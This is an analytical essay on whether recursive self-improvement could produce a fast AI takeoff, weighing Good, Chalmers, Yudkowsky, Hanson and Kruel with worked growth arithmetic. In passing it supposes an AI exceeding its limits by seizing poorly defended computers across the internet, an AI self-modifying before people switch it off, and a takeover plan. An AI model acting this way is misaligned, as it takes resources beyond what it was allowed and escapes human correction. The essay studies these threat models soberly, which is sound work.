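# Whether intelligence can be applied to itself efficiently, and the argument against fast AI takeoff

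## The fast-takeoff thesis and what it claims

AI takeoff is the rise of artificial intelligence from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. A fast takeoff, or "foom", results from recursive self-improvement and lasts only days or weeks. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves itself or a successor, and the improved system then does the next round of improving. The idea goes back to the first decades of computing. The best-known debate about it took place on a blog in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

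Governments and rival firms could monitor and respond to a takeoff that lasted several decades, but they could do almost nothing about one that happened over a weekend. Few skeptics deny that an AI could improve an AI, but they doubt that it could do so quickly or with few resources. Some, like the blogger Alexander Kruel, suspect that intelligence is not very effective at improving intelligence.

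### Good's argument

Luke Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists two early statements of the idea. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and the statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for it in 1959. The version that everyone quotes came six years later, from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. From there the argument is short:

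1. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines would be better designers too, and could design better machines again.

Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo includes this condition, but many quotations omit it. In the third step, a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit.

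Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs a successor ten points better on some scale of intelligence, the successor designs one five points better, the next gain is two and a half points, and the gains keep halving. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as Good required, but the total gain never exceeds twenty points. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink this quickly, and Good gave no reason to expect them. His definition also compares the machine with any one person. No single person designs an advanced AI today, so a machine could outdo every individual researcher and still fall short of the whole field, unless many copies of it worked together.

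In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the argument as three premises, each with a timescale: human-level AI will arrive before long; AI more intelligent than any human will arrive soon after that; and AI as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse will arrive soon after that. Each premise holds unless something such as a war or a decision to stop prevents it. By "soon after" Chalmers meant within decades, though he thought "within years" a reasonable guess and noted that some people say days. Because "soon after" can mean decades, one can accept every premise and still expect a slow takeoff.

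Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which each machine designs a faster one that then finishes its own design work sooner. People often confuse the two. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two years of work as the machine experiences them. The first doubling then takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series ends within four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits would stop the series at some point. But well before those limits apply, the result depends on the assumption that later doublings need no more work than the first.

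### What Yudkowsky added, and Hanson's reply

Good had said little about how long the explosion would take or how many machines would share in it. Yudkowsky took a definite position on both in a series of posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his summary, reprinted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he forecasts "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly make advances that would take people decades.

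The mechanism starts from a distinction between the process that makes improvements and the thing it improves. Natural selection produced better amoebas without changing how natural selection works, and human brains produced better tools that left the brains much as they were. Yudkowsky described the improver in such cases as being on a "protected meta level", where its products don't change it. He allowed a few exceptions. Sex changed natural selection by adding recombination, and writing and science changed how people think, though only shallowly compared with the brain's own complexity. He thought progress sped up after each exception.

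An AI that rewrites its own program would remove the protection, because each improvement would go straight into the improver. Yudkowsky compared the change to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. He thought a weak AI would be like a chimpanzee trying to rewrite its own brain. The process would sustain itself only once the AI could make changes that increased its ability to make further changes, and he pictured this ability extending to a full understanding of its own source code. Past that point, he thought the process would probably either stall or accelerate explosively, because a gradual rise would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

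Yudkowsky also had an answer for people who suspected that each equal gain would need exponentially more rewriting. Selection pressure on the ancestors of humans was roughly constant, yet each step towards the human brain does not seem to have taken exponentially more time. This is some evidence, but it comes from a single lineage, covers only the change from ape to human, and concerns a blind process that had no stock of easy design ideas to use up first. Yudkowsky himself thought such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

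Hanson approached the question through the history of innovation. He imagined a company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it is productive enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated a mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

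Hanson doubted that the team had merely missed a key idea. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In *Foom Debate, Again* he added a historical comparison. Overall growth has risen suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought all three rises came mainly from better ways of sharing innovations, and that the gains spread more equally each time. He called this a "useful if weak" guide, which seems right for a sample of three. He later described the scenario he found implausible in a passage of his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) quotes. In that scenario, a small team and its AI start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find one big innovation in software architecture and then several related ones, and soon outdo the rest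 of the world combined at key tasks of innovation or theft.

Yudkowsky replied on Engelbart that the loop had never closed, because the tools improved but the brains using them did not, whereas an AI's output would feed directly into the system doing the work. Hanson had already objected to the theory in June 2008, months before he brought up Engelbart, arguing that the power to change one's own workings is different from the wisdom to change them usefully. In the same post he tried to test whether changes to the improver had caused the great accelerations of the past, and he found only a loose fit. Perhaps two of five major events in the fossil record belonged to the right class, and writing looked more like a result of farming than a cause of it. Yudkowsky responded that he had not meant to predict growth rates, and that counts of wolves or people are poor measures of the speed of optimisation.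 Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled this. Yudkowsky's response protects the theory from Hanson's data, but it also means that past growth can do little to confirm the theory.

Hanson also expected fast change. Yudkowsky took him to predict, based on past transitions, a future economy that doubles every month. They disagreed most sharply about locality, meaning whether one project could keep its gains to itself and outrun everyone else. An economy full of AIs that trade improvements might grow very fast without any one of them pulling far ahead.

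### Degrees of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the field its usual vocabulary in his book *Superintelligence*. He sorted takeoffs by how long the passage from human level to superintelligence lasts, and *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives his three classes:

| Takeoff | Duration |
|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes to days |
| Moderate | Months or years |
| Slow | Decades or centuries |

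Bostrom also expressed the rate of improvement as the effort going into improving a system ("optimization power") divided by the system's resistance to improvement ("recalcitrance"). A system that works on itself increases the optimization power. Whether it takes off depends on how recalcitrance changes in the meantime, which growth models try to estimate.

Other writers define these speeds differently. The LessWrong forum's entry *AI Takeoff* defines a "hard" takeoff as one lasting minutes, days or months, so a six-month rise is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Yudkowsky claimed something close to days or weeks, and a forecast of months or years, even if alarming, is a different claim. The length of a takeoff also depends on where it is measured from. Good's explosion begins with a machine that already far surpasses any human, so a takeoff measured from that point will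 be shorter than one measured from the first useful AI researcher.

### What an AI's own design consists of

In 2008 it was natural to picture an AI as a program that reads and rewrites its own source code, but engineers build today's systems differently. They first choose an architecture, the mathematical form of a neural network, which specifies how many layers it has and how each layer combines the numbers that reach it. In the training run, the network starts with random values for its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. A training program repeatedly makes small adjustments to those weights until the network predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous collection of writing. For a leading model, this takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. In post-training, engineers adjust the weights further using examples of good answers, ratings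 of the model's own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Finally, they place the model in a harness, the program around it that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

An AI that set out to improve "its own design" would therefore have several quite different things to change. It could rewrite the harness and test the new version within minutes, but the model inside would stay the same. It could also edit the code for the architecture and the training run, which is fairly short and readable. That edit wouldn't change the finished model, though, and someone would have to train a new one, perhaps a small one, to learn whether the edit helped. Most of what the system can do is stored in the weights, which are produced by training rather than written by people. Researchers can interpret the weights only in part, so nothing in a present-day model quite corresponds to the source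 code that Yudkowsky's AI was supposed to understand in full. Good's prediction was closer on this point, since he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry".

How quickly a system can improve depends partly on whether it edits itself or builds a successor. Good and Chalmers wrote about machines that design other machines, while Yudkowsky's central picture was an AI that rewrites itself. Edits in place can follow one another quickly, but a bad edit may damage the system's ability to repair it. Building a successor leaves the old system intact, but if the successor needs a full training run, the generation time (the time one complete round of improvement takes) includes weeks or months of computing. Both routes count as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term more broadly, to include cases in which people do almost all of the work, so a report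 that recursive self-improvement has begun may describe something very far from foom.

A software explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from better software alone, while computing power stays roughly fixed. It may take months or years. Foom, by contrast, need not be limited to software, and Yudkowsky considered an AI that adds hardware by seizing poorly defended computers across the internet. Someone can therefore expect a software explosion and reject foom without contradiction.

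### Four claims that travel together

The fast-takeoff thesis combines four claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. The most modest claim is that self-improvement is possible, which would be true if an AI found a change to its training code that made the next model slightly better.

Whether self-improvement is efficient depends on how much labour, computing power and experimentation each gain requires, including what was used on changes that failed. An AI improves itself inefficiently if the search for a gain uses more computing power than the better model will ever save, or if a few human engineers could have found the same change with fewer resources.

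Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how each round of improvement compares with the one before. An AI that makes itself ten points better every year, using few resources, is improving itself efficiently but not accelerating. Some writers overlook this distinction and treat any feedback as explosive, though its effects can also shrink from round to round.

Self-improvement can accelerate and still be too slow to count as foom. Suppose that each round brings the same gain, the first takes twelve months, and every later round takes nine-tenths as long as the one before. In theory, the process completes infinitely many rounds within ten years, but the first ten rounds take six and a half years. For the whole rise to take only days or weeks, the rounds would have to start very short, shrink much faster, or each bring an enormous gain.

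The efficiency claim deserves the closest attention of the four because the later claims depend on it. If the work required for each gain grows faster than the improved system's capacity to do it, each round of improvement takes longer, and an AI could keep improving itself for years without any takeoff.

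## The argument that intelligence is a poor tool for improving intelligence

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, Alexander Kruel (2011), posting on LessWrong as XiXiDu, gathered objections he had been making on his own blog. He mostly questioned whether a mind can apply its intelligence to itself effectively, and used a separate post to list six premises that a fast takeoff needs. He also doubted that anyone had good grounds for putting the probability of an intelligence explosion well above 1%, and complained that believers treat intelligence as a cornucopia that produces more novelty the more of it there is. His reasons for doubt vary a good deal in strength.

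### Kruel's reasons

Kruel suspected that each increase in intelligence makes the next one require more computation. If so, a rational AI might stop improving itself early, because it could achieve more for the same effort by working on its goals with the intelligence it already has, or by getting better sensors. A later essay with a similar outlook, *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The company pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the money. The research succeeded, and the savings could in principle fund more research, but they are far too small to start a spiral of improvement.

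An AI might find better investments than the widget company did. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) points out that anyone who can reinvest gains should care about their speed as well as their size. He compares a 100-fold return in a year with a 0.1% return in an hour. Reinvested every hour for a year, the hourly return multiplies the original stake more than 6,000 times. An AI would therefore try quick changes to its own code long before it paid for anything like a chip factory. But this strategy depends on the hourly gains continuing, and Kruel doubted that they would.

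Kruel called intelligence "an effective searchlight for unknown unknowns", meaning discoveries that nobody knows to look for. A brighter light reaches further, but the next discovery may also lie further away. An intelligence explosion requires the light's reach to grow faster than the distance to the next discovery. Kruel saw no reason to assume that it does, though he gave no reason to assume that it doesn't. The image also leaves out that many searchers can look in different directions at once, and that much research improves methods whose weaknesses are already known. Kruel distinguished this kind of invention from real discovery, but he thought that a dramatic rise in intelligence would need discovery.

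Kruel thought that intelligence depends on "dumb luck" for real novelty, just as evolution does, and that even Einstein was lucky to be born when earlier discoveries had made his work possible. He also speculated that the noisy, patchwork design of the human brain helps people stumble on things that a more disciplined reasoner would miss. A commenter under his essay replied that innovation is more common where there are more scientists, with more time and closer contact, which would be odd if it were random noise. Researchers can also improve their chances by making more attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a system that makes a hundred thousand can expect about a hundred successes, and its designers can add as much randomness to the search as they like. The role of luck then matters less than the resources each attempt requires, which are far smaller for a change to the harness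 than for one that needs a new training run.

Kruel also asked how anyone could know that a mind is able to handle its own complexity, when many people can't handle the complexity of a worm's brain. If minds become more complicated as they become more capable, they might never be able to understand themselves. But improvement doesn't require full understanding. Natural selection has no understanding and still produced the human brain, and engineers today train networks whose weights they can interpret only in part. An AI that doesn't understand itself can't predict which changes will help, so it has to try them out, which takes more time and computation.

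Kruel's last reason is that a mind can learn some skills only from the world. He imagined a simulated adult human mind with an internet connection that wants to become a pick-up artist. However fast it thinks, it needs some sort of avatar and has to wait for people to react. Kruel contrasted this with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can learn from any environment if it has unlimited computing power. He thought AIXI was as far from a working mind as a Turing machine with an infinite tape is from a real supercomputer. One reader answered that an AI could converse with vast numbers of people at once. That would give it more feedback but wouldn't make any one person reply sooner. Kruel's objection is strong for social skills but weak for programming or mathematics, where a computer can often check an answer almost immediately.

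Kruel added that an AI would have to obtain the money and hardware needed to improve itself using only the intelligence it already had. Yudkowsky's scenario avoids part of this problem because it starts with the AI making better use of computing power it already has or can rent.

### How much harder is too much

The LessWrong contributor DragonGod later stated this doubt more precisely as the "hard intelligence hypothesis". Under this hypothesis, returns on the resources used to raise intelligence are sublinear, so doubling the total resources less than doubles the intelligence.

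Yudkowsky had described an extreme case of this, the "intelligence fizzle", in which an amount of work *w* produces only log(*w*) of improvement. In base 10, a million units of work produce 6 points of improvement. If the AI can then contribute 6 more units of work, the total improvement rises from 6 to about 6.0000026, and further rounds add almost nothing. In 2013 he knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, though he acknowledged that people who expect nothing interesting to happen may see no reason to write papers about it.

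In milder cases, the outcome depends on whether an AI's research ability grows faster than the difficulty of improving it. Suppose each round of improvement raises research ability by 20%, so the AI does 1.2 times as much research per month as before. If each round requires 10% more research than the last, it takes about 92% as long (1.1/1.2), and in theory infinitely many rounds fit into 12 times the length of the first. If each round requires 30% more research than the last, it takes about 8% longer (1.3/1.2). The table assumes that the first round takes one month.

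| Each step harder than the last by | 10 rounds (ability × 6) | 20 rounds (ability × 38) | 50 rounds (ability × 9,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 10 months | just under 12 months |
| 20% | 10 months | 20 months | 50 months |
| 30% | 15 months | 47 months | 54 years |

Difficulty rises in every row. In the top row, the fiftieth step is more than 100 times as hard as the first, yet the AI completes it in about ten hours because its ability has grown even more. A skeptic therefore has to show that gains get harder to find faster than research ability grows, not just that they get harder to find, which almost everyone accepts. Kruel made the same kind of comparison with his searchlight, between the reach of the light and the distance between discoveries.

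Even in the bottom row, where the AI falls further behind the rising difficulty with every round, its research ability multiplies by 38 in about four years because the first round takes only a month. If the first round took a year instead, the months in the table would become years, and the same increase would take almost half a century.

The hard intelligence hypothesis can be true in either situation. Suppose intelligence grows sublinearly, with the square root of the total work put into it. Each doubling of intelligence then takes four times as much work as the one before. If an AI with twice the intelligence does twice as much useful research per month, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If it does five times as much, perhaps because it can solve problems that the earlier version never could, each doubling takes only four-fifths as long. The hypothesis rules out an explosion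 only when combined with a claim about how much a given rise in intelligence increases research output. Economists' growth equations include both this increase and the work needed to raise intelligence.

Kruel's point about slow feedback also changes the calculation. Suppose that 7 days of the first 30-day round in the top row are spent waiting for experimental results, and that no amount of ability can shorten this wait. The remaining 23 days shrink from round to round as before, but the wait doesn't. Fifty rounds now take about 620 days instead of about 355. The rounds still speed up, but the speedup levels off because no round can take less than a week.

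The time each cycle takes can matter as much as the strength of the feedback, as Yudkowsky shows with an example from nuclear physics. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced 1.0006 new neutrons on average. The neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows only that two processes with the same return per cycle can differ in speed by a factor of more than a thousand, and Yudkowsky didn't offer it as evidence about AI.

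Real feedback loops eventually run out. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* cites smartphones, whose sales grew explosively from 2010 until the market filled up around 2015, and invasive species, which spread until they have covered the available territory. Better chips also run chip-design software faster, but this has not led to runaway improvement in chips. These cases make it likely that AI progress will level off, but they don't show at what level, and the essay accepts that it could be somewhat above human ability. It also proposes comparing the pace of AI progress with the growth in research spending. If progress continues only because spending keeps growing exponentially, then each gain costs more than the last, and a takeoff is less likely.

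### Evolution, wings and brains

In 2011, neither side had an AI that did research, so both looked for evidence in nature. Kruel granted that intelligence has advantages over evolution. It can pursue a goal, plan ahead, experiment, copy others' solutions, and reach designs that no series of small improvements leads to. He still thought the overall advantage might be modest, and gave altruism and flight as examples.

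Kruel thought that human designers had produced nothing as ingenious as altruism, which works above the level of the individual. This is a weak argument. Commenters replied that natural selection can explain much of altruism through kinship. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives often carry the same gene, which requires no ingenuity. We also can't infer much from one impressive product about how quickly or efficiently evolution found it, or how often evolution failed.

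Kruel noted that no aircraft matches a bird or an insect for energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. Engineers also didn't go straight from no flight to flight better than nature's. A harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight. The cargo version of the Boeing 747 does better by that measure, with a maximum take-off weight almost double its empty weight, but Kruel answered that the eagle can seize its load from a mountainside. Several readers objected that the comparison ignores size. Weight grows with the cube of an animal's length and strength only with the square, so large flyers are at a disadvantage however good their design. Yudkowsky chose examples that favour the engineers ("wheel beats cheetah, skyscraper beats redwood tree"). These comparisons of finished products settle little, because the winner depends on the measure.

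The designer's speed is more relevant to takeoff, and standard results from genetics support Yudkowsky on this point. A mutation that raises an animal's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6%. The spread takes 875 generations, or nearly 22,000 years at 25 years per generation, whereas an engineer can put a 3% improvement into next year's model.

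This comparison shows that intelligence is an excellent tool for improving wheels and wings, but Kruel asked whether it is a good tool for improving intelligence. People have never redesigned a human brain, so the only direct record of brains improving comes from evolution.

Yudkowsky takes the record of human brain evolution as evidence against steeply diminishing returns. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking on 19%, and extra thinking brought no further benefit, natural selection would favour keeping the energy saving, and brains would shrink. Instead, brains grew as their workings improved. Yudkowsky infers that better neural algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as more efficient lamps can lead people to use more light and spend more on it. The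 record also counts against the view that each equal step in intelligence needs many times more hardware, because brain size increased far less than a hundredfold from early hominids to humans.

Yudkowsky acknowledges limits to this evidence. Most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans probably lies in how the brain works, so the fourfold increase in brain size is weak evidence of what more hardware alone would bring. Among living people, brain size correlates with IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition may explain some of that. Some people have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and he accepts that the returns on larger brains may have levelled off recently, at least in numbers of surviving children. The evidence therefore covers only intelligence up to about the human level, and the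 argument over takeoff is about what happens above it.

He also argues from timing that each step towards the human brain didn't take exponentially longer than the last. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright ape, from *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans, but nobody knows whether these were equal steps in intelligence. Selection for intelligence also probably grew stronger, since rivalry between hominids depended more and more on brains, and stronger selection could hide rising difficulty. Yudkowsky replies that it couldn't hide very much, because if each successive mutation had helped far less, then by the formula above hardly any of them would have spread. This is a good reply, but he admits an exception. If hominids strongly preferred even slightly cleverer mates, tiny gains in ability could have brought large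 gains in offspring.

Intelligence may also have been harder to evolve than it looks, because creatures that wonder how it evolved can exist only where it did, however unlikely that was. Drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky argues that such unlikely steps should be spaced roughly evenly across a planet's history. The few million years between ape and human are too short to contain one. This selection effect may therefore hide a huge difficulty somewhere before the first mice, but probably not in the evolution from ape to human.

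Even if that final stretch was easy, better brains may not explain most of what followed. Once hominids could talk, knowledge could build up across a population and over generations, and a species can gain this ability only once. If it accounts for most of the difference between what chimpanzees and humans can do, a further improvement in brains might bring much less. Yudkowsky suggests that humans may be only 1% of the way past this threshold, because AIs could copy themselves and pass on whole skills. He also concedes that going from nothing to 1% might be worth more than going from 1% to 99%. We can't tell from the fossil record which of these possibilities is right.

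In the worked example's terms, evolution offers some evidence that the steps didn't get much harder between ape and human. Yudkowsky sees no reason for difficulty to rise sharply just above the human level. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests that it could, because today's language models learn mainly from human writing, and a model that surpasses human authors has no better authors to learn from. If this obstacle is real, progress would get harder at almost exactly the human level.

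### The program that taught itself chess

One result bears on that obstacle and also answers Kruel's 2011 question of why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from the rules alone. A reader had suggested having two copies of a program that had learned to play Pac-Man teach each other chess, perhaps as a student project. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the AI company DeepMind used self-play on a much larger scale. DeepMind's program, AlphaZero, started with the rules and an untrained neural network.

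AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses this output to explore several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way. A training program then adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search selected, and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the search stronger, which produces better games for further training.

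AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, while examining about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The same architecture also learned Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player can be both general and strong.

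A few weeks before AlphaZero appeared, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, was evidence for his side. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players after three days of self-play, without studying any human games. It did not need the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries, though Yudkowsky had understood Hanson to treat such knowledge as a barrier to rapid gains. He also noted that Go programs had gone from hopeless against professionals to far better than them in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. If ordinary engineering can produce such jumps, a sudden rise in ability may not require recursive self-improvement. He conceded that Go is a closed system and that the program is clearly not a general AI.

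These results weaken some of Kruel's reasons. AlphaZero found strong play by making an enormous number of attempts and keeping what worked, without needing a noisy human brain or a lucky moment in history. It also passed the human level without better players to learn from, so in at least some fields a learning system doesn't need superhuman examples to surpass humans.

AlphaZero isn't a case of recursive self-improvement, because training made it a superb chess player without making it any better at designing chess programs. Its improved play helped it to learn, but people had written the learning procedure, the search and the network's architecture, and none of these changed during training.

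Chess also avoids most of the difficulties that worried Kruel. A computer can simulate a whole game almost instantly, and the rules determine unambiguously who won, which makes them a perfect evaluator of whether a change is an improvement. Some parts of AI research come close. If an AI rewrites code to run faster, a clock and a set of tests can show within minutes whether it succeeded. But if it invents a training method meant to produce better researchers, someone has to train a model with that method, give it research to do and wait to see whether the research is any good.

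## What a fast takeoff would require

In 2011 Kruel also tried to pin down what a fast takeoff would need. He had spent a year asking people who expected one to name some concrete requirements. Their answers didn't satisfy him, so he drew up his own list. He worded several items as obstacles, but as requirements they are:

1. People develop human-level AI quickly, without a long gradual period in which they can learn from small mistakes.
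2. A gain in intelligence doesn't make the next gain so expensive that the AI would do better to stop.
3. The AI can get the resources it needs, even though nobody has advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule).
4. The AI can learn skills such as manipulating people without waiting a long time for feedback from the world.
5. The AI can keep its goals stable while it changes itself.
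6. The AI's makers give it a target precise enough to measure its own improvement against, yet forget to limit the time, space and energy it may use.

Kruel thought that all six premises had to be true, along with many others he hadn't listed. He therefore called the case for a fast takeoff "conjunctive", meaning that it fails if any premise is false, unlike a disjunctive case, which needs only one of its claims to be true.

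Kruel reworked the list in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, where fast self-improvement has to be logically possible, physically possible and economically feasible. It also has to be the default result of building human-level AI, and people have to build that AI quickly. Kruel used antimatter as an example of something physically possible but not economically feasible. Half a gram would match the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb, but he cited an estimate that producing it would take two billion years.

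### Multiplying the premises

Suppose each of the six premises is 70% likely. If they are independent, meaning that learning one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all six hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If they must be either all true or all false, the chance is 70%.

Partial dependence gives figures in between. For example, improving AI might be either generally easy or generally hard, with even odds. Each premise might have a 95% chance of holding if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard, which still averages 70%. If the premises are otherwise independent, the chance that all six hold is about 37%, three times the figure for fully independent premises. Premises can also conflict, and six premises that are each 70% likely could be impossible to satisfy together. The six separate probabilities are therefore compatible with any chance from 0% to 70% that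 all six hold.

Kruel correctly wrote the probability of a takeoff as the probability that all the premises hold together. Estimating each premise separately and multiplying the results would be a mistake, because the premises depend on one another. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier premises are true. For example, an AI that finds efficient ways to improve itself will need fewer outside resources. The dependence is even clearer in his later list. Anything economically feasible is also physically and logically possible, so if economic feasibility has a 70% chance, all three conditions together have a 70% chance, not the 34% that comes from multiplying three 70% estimates.

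One reader objected that any outcome looks unlikely if someone splits it into enough conditions. The same arithmetic can make a fast takeoff look very likely. If there are six independent routes to one, and each has a 70% chance of being a dead end, the chance that all six are dead ends is 12%, which leaves an 88% chance of a fast takeoff. A reply to *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* calls the choice a false dichotomy, because any yes-or-no claim can be written either as a list of conditions that must all hold or as a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold.

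Kruel fairly answered part of this by arguing that a prediction doesn't become more probable because its supporters refuse to give details, and that a vague claim can rest on many unstated assumptions. His list helps us find those assumptions, but we can't use it to judge how likely a takeoff is until someone estimates how the premises depend on one another and works out what other routes exist.

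### Premises a takeoff can do without

Several readers attacked individual premises. One argued that the speed at which people develop AI doesn't matter, because people will no longer be doing the research once an AI can improve itself. Kruel compared the situation to space travel. If we reach the moon and then need thousands of years to get to the next star, we have time to adapt to the journey. Another reader answered that events could still move very quickly on arrival. The readers were right that slow development doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, though it would give people more time to prepare. Kruel's premise would matter more if intelligence consisted of many separate parts that people had to add one by one, because an AI might then never be able to take over all of the research.

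The premise about cost also needs a small correction, because an improvement that takes a lot of resources and brings no benefit by itself may make several much better ones possible. Kruel doubted that a rational AI would invest in such steps, since it couldn't recognise them in advance. But investors regularly fund uncertain research, which makes sense if the returns from occasional successes cover the losses from failures.

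Kruel illustrated the premise about stable goals with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He argued that it wouldn't risk improving itself until it could prove that the improved version would keep this goal, and that it would have to find the proof with the intelligence it started with.

A reader replied that the AI might gamble. If it achieves 10 units of its goal per day and a change might raise this to 100, the change is worth making whenever the chance of success is above one in ten, even if failure leaves it with nothing. This assumes that the AI must choose now. If it could wait and work on a proof, it would often do better to wait, unless it expected people to switch it off or a rival to overtake it. An AI might also write code for a successor without caring what the successor wants. People, after all, keep learning even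 though what they learn changes their priorities.

Yudkowsky thought that careful developers might require an AI to prove that each change preserved important features of its design. He expected this requirement to put them at a significant disadvantage against less careful competitors. If so, a takeoff doesn't require stable goals, though insisting on them may delay it, and they matter greatly for what happens afterward.

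Kruel also concluded in *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* that if an AI can predict what its improved versions will do, its makers should be able to use the same methods to predict what the AI will do, and so notice any plan to take over. This is a reasonable point about an AI that insists on proof, but an AI that gambles wouldn't have such methods.

The premise about targets covers both the AI's goals and how it measures improvement. Whether the makers forget to limit the AI's use of resources affects how dangerous a takeoff is, but an AI with excellent goals could improve just as quickly. The goal can also be very simple, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible. But whatever the AI's final goal, a fast takeoff still requires it to have some way to measure whether a change has made it more capable.

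### Yudkowsky's minimal conditions

In 2013 Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion would require much less than Good's ultraintelligent machine, and he tried to work out the minimum.

Natural selection produced people by brute force, trying between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ organisms by one rough estimate. Human engineers try far fewer designs but choose them intelligently, and some sixty years of their work on AI hadn't started an explosion either. Yudkowsky saw a wide range of possibilities between these two cases. An AI might make less intelligent changes than a human computer scientist but many more of them, while searching much more efficiently than natural selection. Unlike natural selection, it could also use each improvement in its next search.

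He therefore worried about any AI that combined intelligence and amount of search in a way no earlier process had matched. Researchers build such systems all the time, and none had started a takeoff. Yudkowsky concluded that the next one was very unlikely to start one, but that the chance was much higher that at least one of the many later systems would. He mentioned Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. After *n* cases without the event, the rule gives the next case a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). After 98 new systems without a takeoff, there is a 1% chance that the next will start one and a 50% chance that at least one of the next 99 will. The rule assumes almost no prior knowledge and treats all systems alike, so the example mainly shows how small chances add up.

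Yudkowsky also considered that a weak AI might get stuck when improving itself, as an optimizing compiler does. A compiler translates code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler makes those instructions run faster. Running one on its own code may produce a faster compiler, but its output will be the same as before, so repeating the process gains nothing. A weak AI might get stuck for lack of ability, since a mouse would do little better than chance at redesigning mice. If it did, people would have to keep improving the AI until it could compete with them at computer science. Kruel raised a similar doubt when he asked whether a chimpanzee's brain would soon reach human intelligence if it ran a million times faster.

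At the upper end of the range, Yudkowsky imagined an AI equal to the mathematician John von Neumann that could work on computer science faster, and in more directions at once, than any AI designers before it. He argued that if even this AI couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either. He guessed that an explosion would need much more than an improved compiler but significantly less than this fast von Neumann, and acknowledged that he was guessing mostly from ignorance. Such an AI could be very good at computer science and still poor at manipulating people, so self-improvement doesn't require the social skills in Kruel's premise, though an AI might need them to obtain more resources.

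These conditions concern how capable an AI must be to start improving itself, and they don't determine how long the improvement continues. A fast von Neumann might build a better successor and then find the next one far harder to build. It would also have to wait for training runs to finish, however quickly it thought.

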